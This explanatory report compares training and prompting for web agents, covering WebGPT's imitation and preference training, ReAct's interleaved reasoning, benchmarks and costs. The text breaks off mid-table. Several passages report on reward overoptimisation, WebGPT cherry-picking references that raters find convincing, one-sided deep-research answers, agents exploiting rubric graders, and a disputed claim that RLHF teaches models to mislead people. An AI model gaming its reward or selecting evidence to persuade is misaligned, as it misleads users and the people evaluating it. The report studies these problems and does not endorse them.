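# Fine-tuning versus prompting for language-model web agents: WebGPT, ReAct, Reflexion and SeeAct

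## How a language model acts on the web, and what training and prompting change

A web agent is a language model that pursues a task in a browser. It receives a page, chooses an action such as searching, clicking or typing, receives the resulting page, and repeats this until it finishes or runs out of steps. Developers can make such an agent competent in two broad ways. They can train the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, or they can prompt it, which changes its input and leaves the weights alone. Four systems that appeared between 2021 and 2024, WebGPT, ReAct, Reflexion and SeeAct, largely shaped the debate between these two approaches.

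A language model by itself only turns text, or text and images, into text. A surrounding program, the scaffold, assembles the prompt, passes in the page, converts the model's output into a browser command and keeps a record of earlier steps. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this program the harness and treat an agent as a model plus its harness. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold.

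### One purchase, step by step

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simulated online shop for studying web agents. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which has the same first author, gives its model a worked example of a purchase from that shop. The customer wants a 3-ounce bottle of bright citrus deodorant for sensitive skin, for less than $50.

The agent first searches for "3 ounce bright citrus deodorant sensitive skin". It clicks the first of the shop's 50 results, a bright citrus deodorant at $10.99. The product page has five scent options, three sizes and a Buy Now button. The agent clicks the bright citrus option, then the single 3-ounce bottle, and finally Buy Now, its fifth action.

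Each step is easy, but the right choice depends on what came before. The Buy Now button appears as soon as the product page opens, and an agent that pressed it two clicks early would have bought the deodorant without choosing a scent or a size. After the click on the scent, the shop returns only one line confirming the click, so an agent with no record of earlier pages would have no basis for choosing its next action.

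In the usual notation, oₜ is the observation at step t (here, a page) and aₜ is the action. The context is everything so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), with the customer's instruction at the start. The policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible action in that context. At the third step of the purchase, the context contains the instruction, the query, the results, the first click and the product page. A good policy then puts most of its probability on the two option buttons and very little on Buy Now.

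Scaffolds differ in how much of this history they keep. SeeAct, introduced by Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, gives its model the task, the current page and a list of its earlier actions, but not the earlier pages, because web pages are very long.

### What the model receives as "the page"

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers agents the same page in three forms. The first is raw HTML, the source code that the browser turns into a page. It includes nearly everything, much of which a user doesn't need. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) collected pages from 137 real websites and counted an average of 1,135 elements per page. Zheng and colleagues report that one page with 423 elements came to 186,490 tokens (the word fragments that models process) as HTML, but only 1,445 tokens as an image. To shorten the input,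 Deng and colleagues trained a small model to rank a page's elements, then gave the large model only the top-ranked elements and their surroundings.

The accessibility tree is a more compact form, a simplified list of page elements with each element's role (such as link or button), text and properties. WebArena also numbers each element, so an agent can choose where to click by picking from the list. To click "[1582] Add to Cart", for example, it answers "click [1582]".

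The third form is a screenshot, which shows the page as a person would see it, including photographs and layout. It requires a multimodal model, which takes images as well as text. Screenshots also create the problem of grounding: even when the model describes the right action in words ("click the search button"), the agent must still turn that description into an operation on the right element. Agents can also combine the forms. The one in *OpenWebVoyager* (2024) uses both screenshots and the text of the accessibility tree.

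### Training changes the weights

The policy is now written π_θ(a | c), where θ is the model's weights. A developer can change two parts of it, θ and c. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, changes θ.

Imitation learning is the simpler kind of training. Developers record people (or a stronger model) doing the task, then adjust the weights to make the recorded actions more probable. Training minimises the average of −log π_θ(a | c), where a is the recorded action. For *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues recorded 1,012 human shopping trajectories, where a trajectory is the full record of one attempt. They used 1,421 search queries from these trajectories to train one model to search, and 9,558 clicks to train another to choose. The resulting agent bought a fully satisfactory product for 29.1% of the test instructions. A simple rule that searched for the instruction word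 for word and bought the first result did so for 9.6%, and expert human shoppers did so for 59.6%.

In reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its own actions, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to it. A common version minimises −(Rₜ − V(oₜ)) log π_θ(aₜ | cₜ), where Rₜ is the reward from step t onwards and V(oₜ) is a learned estimate of Rₜ based on the page oₜ. The update makes the action more probable if the reward exceeds the estimate and less probable if it falls short.

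The reward shapes what the agent learns, sometimes in ways its designers don't want. *WebShop* computes it as the share of the requested attributes, options and price limit that the purchase satisfies, scaled down if the product is of the wrong type. When Yao, Chen and colleagues added reinforcement learning after imitation, the average score rose from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, but the share of perfect purchases fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. The agent's average trajectory length fell from 9.4 to 4.8, and it got worse at picking options such as size and colour. Partial credit probably encouraged quick, nearly right purchases. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage did worse than the crude rule, which is why developers usually run the two in sequence.

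Developers can compute the reward for a shopping task with a formula. When no formula exists, as with the quality of a written answer, they can train a reward model on people's preferences to score the output, as WebGPT did.

### Prompting changes the context

Prompting leaves θ unchanged and alters c. The developer can add instructions, worked examples, or memory text such as notes from earlier in the task or from a previous attempt. When a model learns a task from such material without any change to its weights, researchers call this in-context learning. Yao, Zhao and colleagues used the deodorant purchase this way, giving it as the only example to PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, before the model acted in the shop.

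Training needs more data and computing power up front than prompting does. Deng and colleagues hired crowdworkers to propose and demonstrate tasks, then checked all 2,411 demonstrations themselves and kept 2,350. Once trained, though, an agent can be small and quick. The *WebShop* agents took under 8 seconds per purchase on the real Amazon site, where people took 815 seconds on average.

Prompting needs almost no data, but it needs a model capable enough to use the prompt, and every step costs money. If the scaffold keeps every page in the context, the model processes one page at the first step, two at the second and so on, for a total of 55 pages over ten steps, unless the system stores and reuses earlier computation. Deng and colleagues could afford to test GPT-4 on only 50 tasks per setting. Prices have fallen since, but prompted agents can still be expensive to run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*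 (2025) lists ten runs of prompted agents on the same 300 web tasks, at costs from $171 to $1,610, or roughly 57 cents to $5.37 a task. The most expensive run was less accurate than the cheapest (39.3% against 42.3%). Claude Sonnet 4 cost $246 with the SeeAct scaffold and $1,577 with another scaffold, Browser-Use, which raised accuracy by about three points.

Fine-tuning and prompting overlap more than the notation suggests. A "prompted" model has already been through extensive training, and a fine-tuned one still reads a prompt. Deng and colleagues' GPT-4 agent combined the two approaches, using a small trained model followed by a large prompted one. In practice, the dispute is over whether a developer should spend the next month on fine-tuning or on prompting.

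### Why long tasks are hard

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task, the agent completes t steps with probability pᵗ. An agent that is 95% reliable per step finishes a ten-step task about 60% of the time and a twenty-step task about 36% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve for the length of task that an agent completes with probability s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p). An agent with 95% reliability per step has an even chance of completing a task of 13 or 14 steps, and one with 99% reliability has an even chance at about 69 steps. An improvement of four percentage points, hardly visible on a test of single steps, therefore makes the feasible task about five times longer.

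The formula is a useful first estimate, but it describes real agents poorly because it assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. In *Mind2Web*, the largest model that Deng and colleagues fine-tuned got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks from familiar websites. Tasks in the dataset average 7.3 actions, so independence would predict success on about 0.8% of them, but the model completed 5.2%. The errors must therefore cluster, with some tasks short or easy throughout and others going wrong at many steps. The test shows the model the correct recorded page at every step, whatever it did before, so one mistake cannot lead it to a wrong page. Software agents show a similar pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of repeated runs by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In 83% of cases, an agent's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed,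 compared with about 60% expected under independence.

An agent's mistakes on a working website can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of keeping a running sum of numbers looked up in a list, then inserted errors into the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the later answers became, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided the effect, so it may affect current agents less than those of 2022. An agent that loses its record of an error may also repeat it. *AMBER* (2026) describes two web agents that both tried a "clear" command the browser did not accept. One kept a note of the error and finished at step 9. The other overwrote its note, issued the same command eight times in all, and finished at step 24.

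Some failures have little to do with the agent's choices. *OpenWebRL* (2026) examined 100 failed attempts on live sites and attributed 51 of them to pages that would not load, access restrictions and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

The formula is also too pessimistic because many mistakes on the web are reversible. An agent that opens the wrong product can go back, and one that sets the wrong filter can reset it. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) saw OpenAI's agent Operator recheck the task's requirements and correct its own filters, which they count among the reasons it outperformed its rivals. But some actions, such as placing an order or sending a message, can't be undone by going back, and agents don't reliably try to recover from mistakes. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) deliberately pushed desktop agents off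 course and found that they seldom returned to a sound state unprompted. Explicitly telling a model to restore a particular earlier state raised the recovery success rate more than tenfold, so the models were already able to recover but had not been prompted to do so.

### The tests

Five benchmarks recur in this report. *WebShop* is a simulated shop with 1.18 million products taken from Amazon and 12,087 written instructions. *Mind2Web* has 2,350 tasks with recorded human solutions on saved pages, and it tests agents separately on new tasks, new websites and new domains. Scoring agents against such recordings is called offline evaluation. Its main measure is the step success rate, the share of steps on which the agent picks the recorded element and operation.

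The other three use online evaluation, in which the agent acts on working websites and is scored on the outcome. *WebArena* sets 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of a shop, a forum, a code repository and a content management system, and a program checks the result, such as whether an order now exists. In 2023 its best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. *WebVoyager* (2024) sets tasks on 15 live sites, such as Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. Online-Mind2Web, which Xue and colleagues released in 2025, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, grouped by the number of steps a person needs. Average success across six agents was 31.6 percentage points lower on tasks of six to ten steps than on tasks of up to five, and another 15.4 points lower on longer tasks.

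### Four positions

WebGPT represents the case for training a model on human demonstrations of browsing, then rewarding it for answers people prefer. In ReAct, Yao, Zhao and colleagues argue that a large model with fixed weights can do without such training if it reasons in words between actions. Reflexion extends this approach to learning by having the model write down lessons from a failed attempt and read them before the next. In SeeAct, Zheng and colleagues argue that a model that sees the rendered page can already plan well on unfamiliar websites, and that the main remaining obstacle is grounding, or turning those plans into actions on the right page elements.

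## The case for training: WebGPT learns to browse from people

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, that answers open-ended questions by browsing the web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) relied on Microsoft's Bing to find relevant pages and on GPT-3's existing ability to read a passage and write fluently about it. They trained the model to decide what to search for, which result to open, which lines to keep and when to stop.

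WebGPT gives two reasons for training. GPT-3 could not use the browser without it, because it did not know the format of the commands. Demonstrations by people would fix that, but a model that only copies people is unlikely to do much better than they do, since copying does not directly optimise the quality of the answer. WebGPT therefore also asked people which of two finished answers was better, and trained the model to produce answers they would prefer.

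The point about commands is limited, because a developer can also explain a format in a prompt. Nakano and colleagues don't report testing GPT-3 with a prompt that explained the commands and gave a few examples. Their results show that training works, but not how well prompting would have worked.

### A browser made of text

At each step, WebGPT's scaffold gives the model a text summary of the browser's state, without images or layout. The summary includes the question, the text of the page at the cursor and a record of past actions. The model replies with one command.

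| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Clicked on link | Opens the link with a given number |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next occurrence of a phrase |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| Scrolled down, Scrolled up | Moves one, two or three screens |
| Top, Back | Returns to the top of the page, or to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
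| End: Nonsense, Controversial | Stops browsing and skips the answer |

Any other text counts as an invalid action, which uses up a step and does nothing. The browser has no command for filling in forms, which limits the harm the model could do with live web access.

At each step, the scaffold discards the previous prompt and writes a new summary, so the model retains only what the summary includes from earlier pages. This keeps the computation per step roughly constant.

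The drawback is that the model loses access to any text it has read but not quoted. The scaffold saves each quoted passage with the page's title and domain. Browsing ends when the model issues an End command, runs out of actions (the limit was 100 in the evaluations) or reaches its limit on quotations. The model then receives the question and the saved quotations, but not the full pages, and writes an answer that cites the quotations.

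### What people contributed

Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", such as why certain words count as bad. To stop the model from looking up the forum's own answers, Nakano and colleagues removed Reddit and Quora from the search results. They also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer.

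WebGPT used 56 contractors, five of whom produced about half the data. The contractors recorded 6,209 demonstrations in a graphical version of the browser, at around 15 minutes each. They also made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of model-written answers, at around 10 minutes each. That comes to roughly 1,550 hours of demonstrating and 3,600 hours of comparing.

The references were mainly meant to help the contractors who compared answers. Checking an arbitrary factual claim can take expertise and a long search, and two checkers may well still disagree. Checking whether a quoted passage supports the claim is much easier. The contractors therefore did no research of their own. They judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, then gave an overall verdict, considering unsupported information first. Even so, two contractors agreed on only 73% of verdicts. For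 most of the project, the claim-by-claim check was optional in nine out of ten comparisons, and only the overall verdict was used in training.

### Four ways of using the data

**Behaviour cloning** is the imitation learning described in the previous section. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion weights to reproduce the demonstrators' commands and answers.

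**Reward modelling** turns the comparisons into a score. The reward model reads a question and an answer with its references, and outputs a number r. Training fits these numbers so that

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give each answer an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance. A tie counts as half a vote for each answer. WebGPT trained its final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and used the rest for evaluation.

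**Reinforcement learning** starts from the cloned model and lets it browse and answer by itself. The algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. The model earned the reward model's score for its finished answer, minus a penalty for drifting away from the cloned model:

reward = r − β Σ log[π_θ(a | c) / π_BC(a | c)].

Here π_BC is the cloned model, the sum runs over everything the model writes, and β was 0.02. The average of that sum is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

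The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters. A policy trained hard enough to maximise the reward model's score will find answers that the reward model overrates and people dislike, which is called overoptimisation. Nakano and colleagues stopped training the largest model at a divergence of about 12 nats per attempt (a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural). They also found that writing the answer explained slightly more of the variation in score than browsing did, although it took far fewer steps. So after each attempt they had the model write 15 more answers from the same quotations, which roughly doubled how much it learned from each attempt.

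In **best-of-n sampling**, or rejection sampling, the cloned model makes n separate attempts at a question, each with its own searches and quotations, and the scaffold returns the answer that the reward model scores highest. Only the reward model needs further training, but answering takes about n times as much compute. Nakano and colleagues looked for good trade-offs between model size and number of attempts, and chose 4 attempts for the smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest.

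### Results

People preferred the answers of the largest WebGPT model, with best-of-64 sampling, to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. An earlier system scored 23% against the same Reddit answers, though it used much less computing power.

The 56% matters more for the argument because both sets of answers in that evaluation had references that raters could check and were written in a similar style. Many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort answers, so beating the best of them is less impressive. Imitation alone would not normally take a model past 50% against the people it imitates, so Nakano and colleagues take the result as a sign that the comparisons were essential. They acknowledge that a model trained only to imitate people could still beat them by being more consistent.

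WebGPT also reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. The model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The second figure matters because a model can score well on truth by saying very little. The largest GPT-3, for example, replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions when given a prompt designed to encourage careful answers. Every WebGPT model beat every GPT-3 model on both measures, though people still did better. But GPT-3 had no browser in this test, so some of WebGPT's advantage may come from web access rather than training.

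A test on trivia questions gives some idea of how well the skill transfers, since only 143 of the demonstrations had used questions from that dataset. Nakano and colleagues took the cloned model, without a reward model, and fine-tuned a second GPT-3 on 256 questions to extract a short answer from WebGPT's long one. Together, the two models answered 69.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-3 with the same fine-tuning but no WebGPT answer to read got 58.7%, and the best specialised system of the time got 70.5%.

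### How much the comparisons were worth

For the largest model, people preferred best-of-64 answers to those of the plain cloned model 68% of the time. They preferred the answers of the reinforcement-learning model to the cloned model's 58% of the time. Inverting the sigmoid turns these percentages into differences in reward:

- best-of-64: ln(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.75
- reinforcement learning: ln(0.58/0.42) ≈ 0.32

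Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the cloned model's score by about 0.13. At that rate, matching best-of-64 by cloning alone would take 0.75/0.13 ≈ 5.8 doublings, or about 56 times as many demonstrations. Collecting those roughly 340,000 demonstrations would take about 85,000 hours. Matching reinforcement learning would take about 2.5 doublings, or 34,000 demonstrations. Collecting the comparisons took only 3,600 hours, although best-of-64 also needs far more compute for every later answer.

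These figures are extrapolations. Nakano and colleagues measured the 0.13 on fractions of their 6,000 demonstrations, and the trend may not hold at 50 times that number. If the gains from cloning level off as it approaches the demonstrators' level, which seems likely, no number of demonstrations would be enough.

The same arithmetic suggests how the cloned model compared with the demonstrators. A 56% preference over the demonstrators corresponds to a reward lead of 0.24. If reward differences add up, the cloned model was about 0.51 behind the demonstrators, and people would have preferred its answers only 37% of the time. The reinforcement-learning model would have reached about 45%, so on this estimate WebGPT outperformed the demonstrators only with best-of-n sampling.

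WebGPT measures how performance changes with more demonstrations using a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, because human evaluation of every variant would have cost too much. The original reward model's scores are unreliable for the answers it selected, since the highest score among 64 answers reflects both the answer's quality and the model's error in its favor.

To estimate the quality of best-of-n efficiently, Nakano and colleagues drew a larger batch of N answers and sorted them by the original model's score. They then took a weighted average of the second model's scores. The weight for the answer ranked i-th from the bottom was C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), the chance that it ranks highest in a random group of n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, with three answers and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The estimates predicted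 human preferences well for n up to 64.

Best-of-n beat reinforcement learning even though both used the same reward model. Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons, without testing them separately. Best-of-n uses more computation because it makes many attempts. The web is also unpredictable, and a model that makes 64 attempts can visit many more sites and choose with hindsight. Finally, reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, needs careful tuning.

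Their remaining reason is overoptimisation. The reward model had learned mostly from answers by cloned models and best-of-n sampling, so it may have been less reliable on the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning produced. This explanation fits the size of the drift. Reinforcement learning reached a divergence of 12 nats, while picking the best of 64 can reach at most ln 64, or about 4.2 nats, because it can make any given attempt at most 64 times more likely than before. Combining the two methods improved little on best-of-n alone, perhaps because reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts more alike and leaves less to choose from.

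Nakano and colleagues at first saw a much larger gap between cloning and reinforcement learning. They closed much of it just by tuning how many times the cloned model went through the demonstrations and how much randomness it used when writing. This is a reason to be cautious about any comparison of training methods.

### Preference is not truth

WebGPT's raters rewarded answers that looked well supported. An answer can quote real passages accurately and still mislead if the model picks passages from only one side. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure encourages this, because a model does well by choosing references that raters find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly. In its summary of the project, OpenAI concluded that citations would eventually not be enough for judging accuracy, and reported early signs of cherry-picking.

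WebGPT offers little direct evidence on how a question's slant affects the answer. Nakano and colleagues wrote sceptical, neutral and affirming questions about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. Affirming questions, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", tended to draw more inaccurate answers. But the models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the slant of the question had no clear effect on that. Because the test had just 60 questions, Nakano and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

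For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected more than 12,000 votes from a public site where users compare two anonymous answers from models with web search. Users favoured answers with more citations. In a model of the votes on a sample of about 800 conversations, citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant citations had one of 0.273. These are correlations, but they suggest that many users don't check whether a citation supports the claim.

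Researchers judging answers about scientific literature behave differently. In *SciArena* (2025), voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and found a slight preference for more varied sources but fewer citations overall. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. The bias therefore depends on who is judging and probably on how closely they look. WebGPT's contractors had detailed instructions and the references, but they could usually skip the claim-by-claim check, so I would place them somewhere between the two groups.

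It is less clear than it once seemed whether training on human preferences makes models better at fooling people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that such training made a model more convincing to time-pressed raters without making it better at the task. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the original paper's code. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim.

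WebGPT's weakness on unfamiliar questions is easier to see on TruthfulQA. One question asks whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. GPT-3 declined to comment. WebGPT found an unreliable source and answered that one can "make a wish come true by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues picked this example to show a failure, but they also report that the model sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources on this test. They suspect this happened because the questions were too unlike those from ELI5. Citing a source makes such an answer worse, because readers tend to trust answers with citations more.

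A reward model also cannot correct a bias that it shares with the agent. Nakano and colleagues sampled 64 answers from the cloned model to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty mentioned America, and only four focused on another named culture. The answer with the highest reward score pointed out that there is no standard wedding, but only in reference to American weddings.

"Deep research" products, which browse at length and write reports with citations, still give one-sided answers. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found them in response to between 54.7% and 94.8% of debate questions, depending on the product. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes how this can happen even when every citation is correct. Early findings influence later queries and the decision to stop, so the agent reads a selective sample of the evidence, and checking its citations cannot reveal what it never opened.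 Nakano and colleagues had suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, which is aimed at this selective reading.

### How developers train search agents now

Developers still use imitation and reinforcement learning, but they rely on far fewer people. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used no demonstrations. The model gets a short prompt on how to mark a search query and a final answer, and it learns the rest by reinforcement. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose not to use a learned reward model, partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward.

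With this method, a model of 7 billion weights averaged 43.1% across seven question-answering datasets. A model of the same size averaged 30.4% when given retrieved passages, and 20.6% with Search-o1, which prompts the model to search while reasoning. Jin and colleagues trained the model only on the words it had written itself, and the average fell to 34.3% without this restriction. The experiment also weakens one of the 2021 arguments for demonstrations, because a few sentences in a prompt were now enough to teach the command format. However, these models had also had much more training than GPT-3 before the experiment began.

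Exact matching has its own problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) applied a similar method to a model of 0.8 billion weights and raised its average score from 9.2% to between 27.1% and 30.7%. The exact-match reward did worse than the two that gave partial credit, even when success was measured by exact matches. Partial credit had probably encouraged hasty purchases in *WebShop*, but a weak search agent may need it, because the algorithm can't learn from a question if every attempt scores zero.

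Long reports have no reference answer, so developers grade them with rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. According to its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained its research agent by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, some with known answers and others with rubrics, and used a reasoning model as the grader. Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes building questions and rubrics from review articles, then recording a stronger "teacher" system as it works through the questions.

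In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) show most clearly what each stage adds. They first trained an open model with 8 billion weights to imitate 16,000 trajectories from GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning, with one language model grading the answers and another revising the rubrics during training. Some of the new rubric items penalised tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise the citation score. The model's average over four benchmarks was 31.9 with prompting and search tools, 53.9 after imitation and 65.6 after reinforcement learning.

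GPT-5, the teacher, averaged 51.3 with the same search tools and 65.8 with a different search setup. Imitation brought the small model to about its teacher's level with the same tools, and training with the reward raised its score further, much as Nakano and colleagues had argued in 2021. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) gives the same explanation, that imitation ties a model to fixed examples while reinforcement learning lets it discover its own strategies. However, the benchmarks also grade with rubrics, so part of the last gain may come from learning what such graders favor.

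Replacing human raters with a model changes the cherry-picking problem but doesn't solve it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a grading model to see when the agent in training began to exploit them. Grading models also have biases that nobody planted. Hou and colleagues found that one such model marked answers down for extra citations by 12.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for researchers.

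Outsiders also have trouble telling which parts of these methods matter. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) argues that setups vary so much between studies that the causes of improvement remain unclear. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) adds that developers who release an agent typically publish the model and its training data, but not a runnable version of the reward.

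## The case for prompting: ReAct interleaves reasoning and action

ReAct, introduced in 2022, prompts a very large model to write out its reasoning between actions. Yao and colleagues, who developed it, object that WebGPT relies on expensive human feedback and has no explicit place for reasoning. People spent about 5,000 hours producing the demonstrations and comparisons used to train WebGPT. For the shopping benchmark WebShop, ReAct's prompt contained one worked example of a purchase, with two short thoughts added.

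### How a thought works

An ordinary agent chooses each action from a set A. On WebShop, A consists of searches and clicks. ReAct enlarges this set to

Â = A ∪ L,

where L is everything that can be written in language. An element of L is a thought. If the model picks an action from A, the website responds, and the context gains the action and a new observation: cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁). If it picks a thought âₜ from L, nothing happens on the website, and only the thought joins the context: cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ). On WebShop the model writes a thought in the same format as a command, and the scaffold simply answers "OK."

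A thought can still affect what the agent does, because the next action depends on the context. Without thoughts, the model has to produce an action directly, with probability π(a | c). With a thought z, it first writes z and then acts with z in view, so the overall probability of action a is

Σ_z π(z | c) π(a | c, z).

This sum need not equal the π(a | c) of a model that acts immediately. Suppose a results page lists three products and the customer has set four conditions. Picking the right product in one step means making up to twelve comparisons without writing any of them down. A model that first writes which conditions each product fails can make the comparisons one at a time, which makes the final choice easy. However, a mistaken thought also stays in the context and influences every later step.

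In ReAct, the model can use thoughts to break a goal into parts, recall everyday knowledge, pick out the relevant part of a page, note what it has already done, or change its plan after a failure. Yao and colleagues argue that because L, the space of possible thoughts, is unlimited, learning from scratch which thoughts are useful would be difficult. They therefore use a model already trained on a great deal of human reasoning and show it a few examples. These are simple to make, since a person just solves a task and types in their thoughts along the way.

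The examples also determine how often the model writes a thought. For question answering, Yao and colleagues use dense thoughts, one before every action. For shopping and a household game, where a task can take dozens of actions, they use sparse thoughts, which appear only at a few important points, and let the model decide when to write one.

### One purchase with and without thoughts

Yao and colleagues show two attempts at the same WebShop instruction, which asks for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for less than $50. Both agents use PaLM, and both prompts include the deodorant purchase described earlier as an example. In the prompt for one agent, called Act, the example has no thoughts.

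The two agents type the same query and get the same results. The first product is a pack of 100 strawberry banana crisps for $85, the second is a variety pack of fruit snacks, and the third is a six-pack of banana crisps. Act clicks the first product and then Buy Now. It buys the wrong flavour and quantity, goes at least $35 over budget, and scores 0.125 out of 1.

Before clicking anything, the ReAct agent writes a thought rejecting the first product for its flavour and the second because it isn't banana chips. It writes that the third isn't apple cinnamon either, but chooses to check it first. The product page offers eleven flavours, including apple cinnamon, and three pack sizes. After writing another thought about which options fit the request, the agent clicks apple cinnamon, then the pack of 16, then Buy Now, and scores 1.0.

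The deodorant example has thoughts at the same two points, after the search results and after the product page. One of them mistakenly counts a ginger deodorant among the bright citrus ones, but the agent still compared the banana products sensibly. It seems to have learned from the example when to stop and compare, and PaLM could already do the comparing.

### Shopping and a household game

The table gives the WebShop results on 500 test instructions. The two trained agents are the ones from *WebShop*.

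| Agent | Average score | Fully satisfactory purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Imitation | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| PaLM, acting only | 62.3 | 30.1% |
| PaLM, ReAct | 66.6 | 40.0% |
| Expert human shoppers | 82.1 | 59.6% |

With 500 instructions, the standard error of the difference between the two PaLM agents is about three percentage points, so a ten-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance, though it comes from a single prompt. The human experts looked at far more products and reworded their searches more often, which was still difficult for the prompted agents.

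The household game is ALFWorld, which runs entirely in text. A typical task is to put a clean knife on a countertop. The player has to guess where a knife might be, walk there, pick it up, take it to the sink, clean it and carry it to the counter. A game can have more than 50 locations and take even an expert more than 50 steps. Yao and colleagues wrote three solutions for each of six types of task and made six prompts from different pairs of them. They compared these with BUTLER, an agent trained by imitation on about 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task.

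ReAct succeeded in 71% of 134 new games with the best of its six prompts, and in 57% on average. Prompting for actions without reasoning reached 45% with its best prompt, and BUTLER reached 37% in the best of eight runs. The 71% figure overstates what a developer could expect, since they wouldn't know in advance which prompt would do best on the test. But even ReAct's worst prompt, at 48%, beat the best results of the other two methods.

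The transcripts suggest why. In one game, Act found the knife and then tried to clean it without going to the sink. The game returned a message that nothing happened, and the agent repeated the same few useless commands until the attempt ended. In the same game, ReAct wrote that it had the knife and next needed to go to the sink. A note like this mostly restates the transcript, but it puts the relevant fact right before the decision.

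Yao and colleagues also tested whether the kind of thought mattered. They rewrote the examples so that the thoughts only broke down the goal and repeated the current subgoal, without working out when a subgoal was complete, what came next or where an object was likely to be. The best prompt of this kind succeeded in 53% of games, compared with 71% for full thoughts. In the knife game, this agent wrote that it needed "a clean knife", picked up a dirty one, put it on the counter without cleaning it, and then kept trying to put it there again.

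Another advantage of written thoughts is that a person can edit them. In one game that the agent was failing, Yao and colleagues deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed the task. A trained policy is much harder to correct mid-task because its mistakes come from its weights.

### Questions and failures

ReAct did less well at answering questions. It was tested on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia articles, and FEVER, a set of claims to be checked against Wikipedia. The agent could retrieve the first five sentences of an article by searching for its name, look up a phrase within the article, or finish with an answer. Yao and colleagues deliberately made this search tool weak so that the model would have to reason about what to look up.

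The ReAct paper compares ReAct with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing but cannot search. On HotpotQA, ReAct gave the exact reference answer 27.4% of the time, compared with 29.4% for chain of thought and 25.7% for a version that acted without written reasoning. On FEVER, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain of thought 56.3%. FEVER's true and false claims may differ only in a small detail, so checking the article is more useful there.

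Yao and colleagues labelled 200 HotpotQA attempts by hand, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each method, to find out what went wrong.

| | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | | |
| Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
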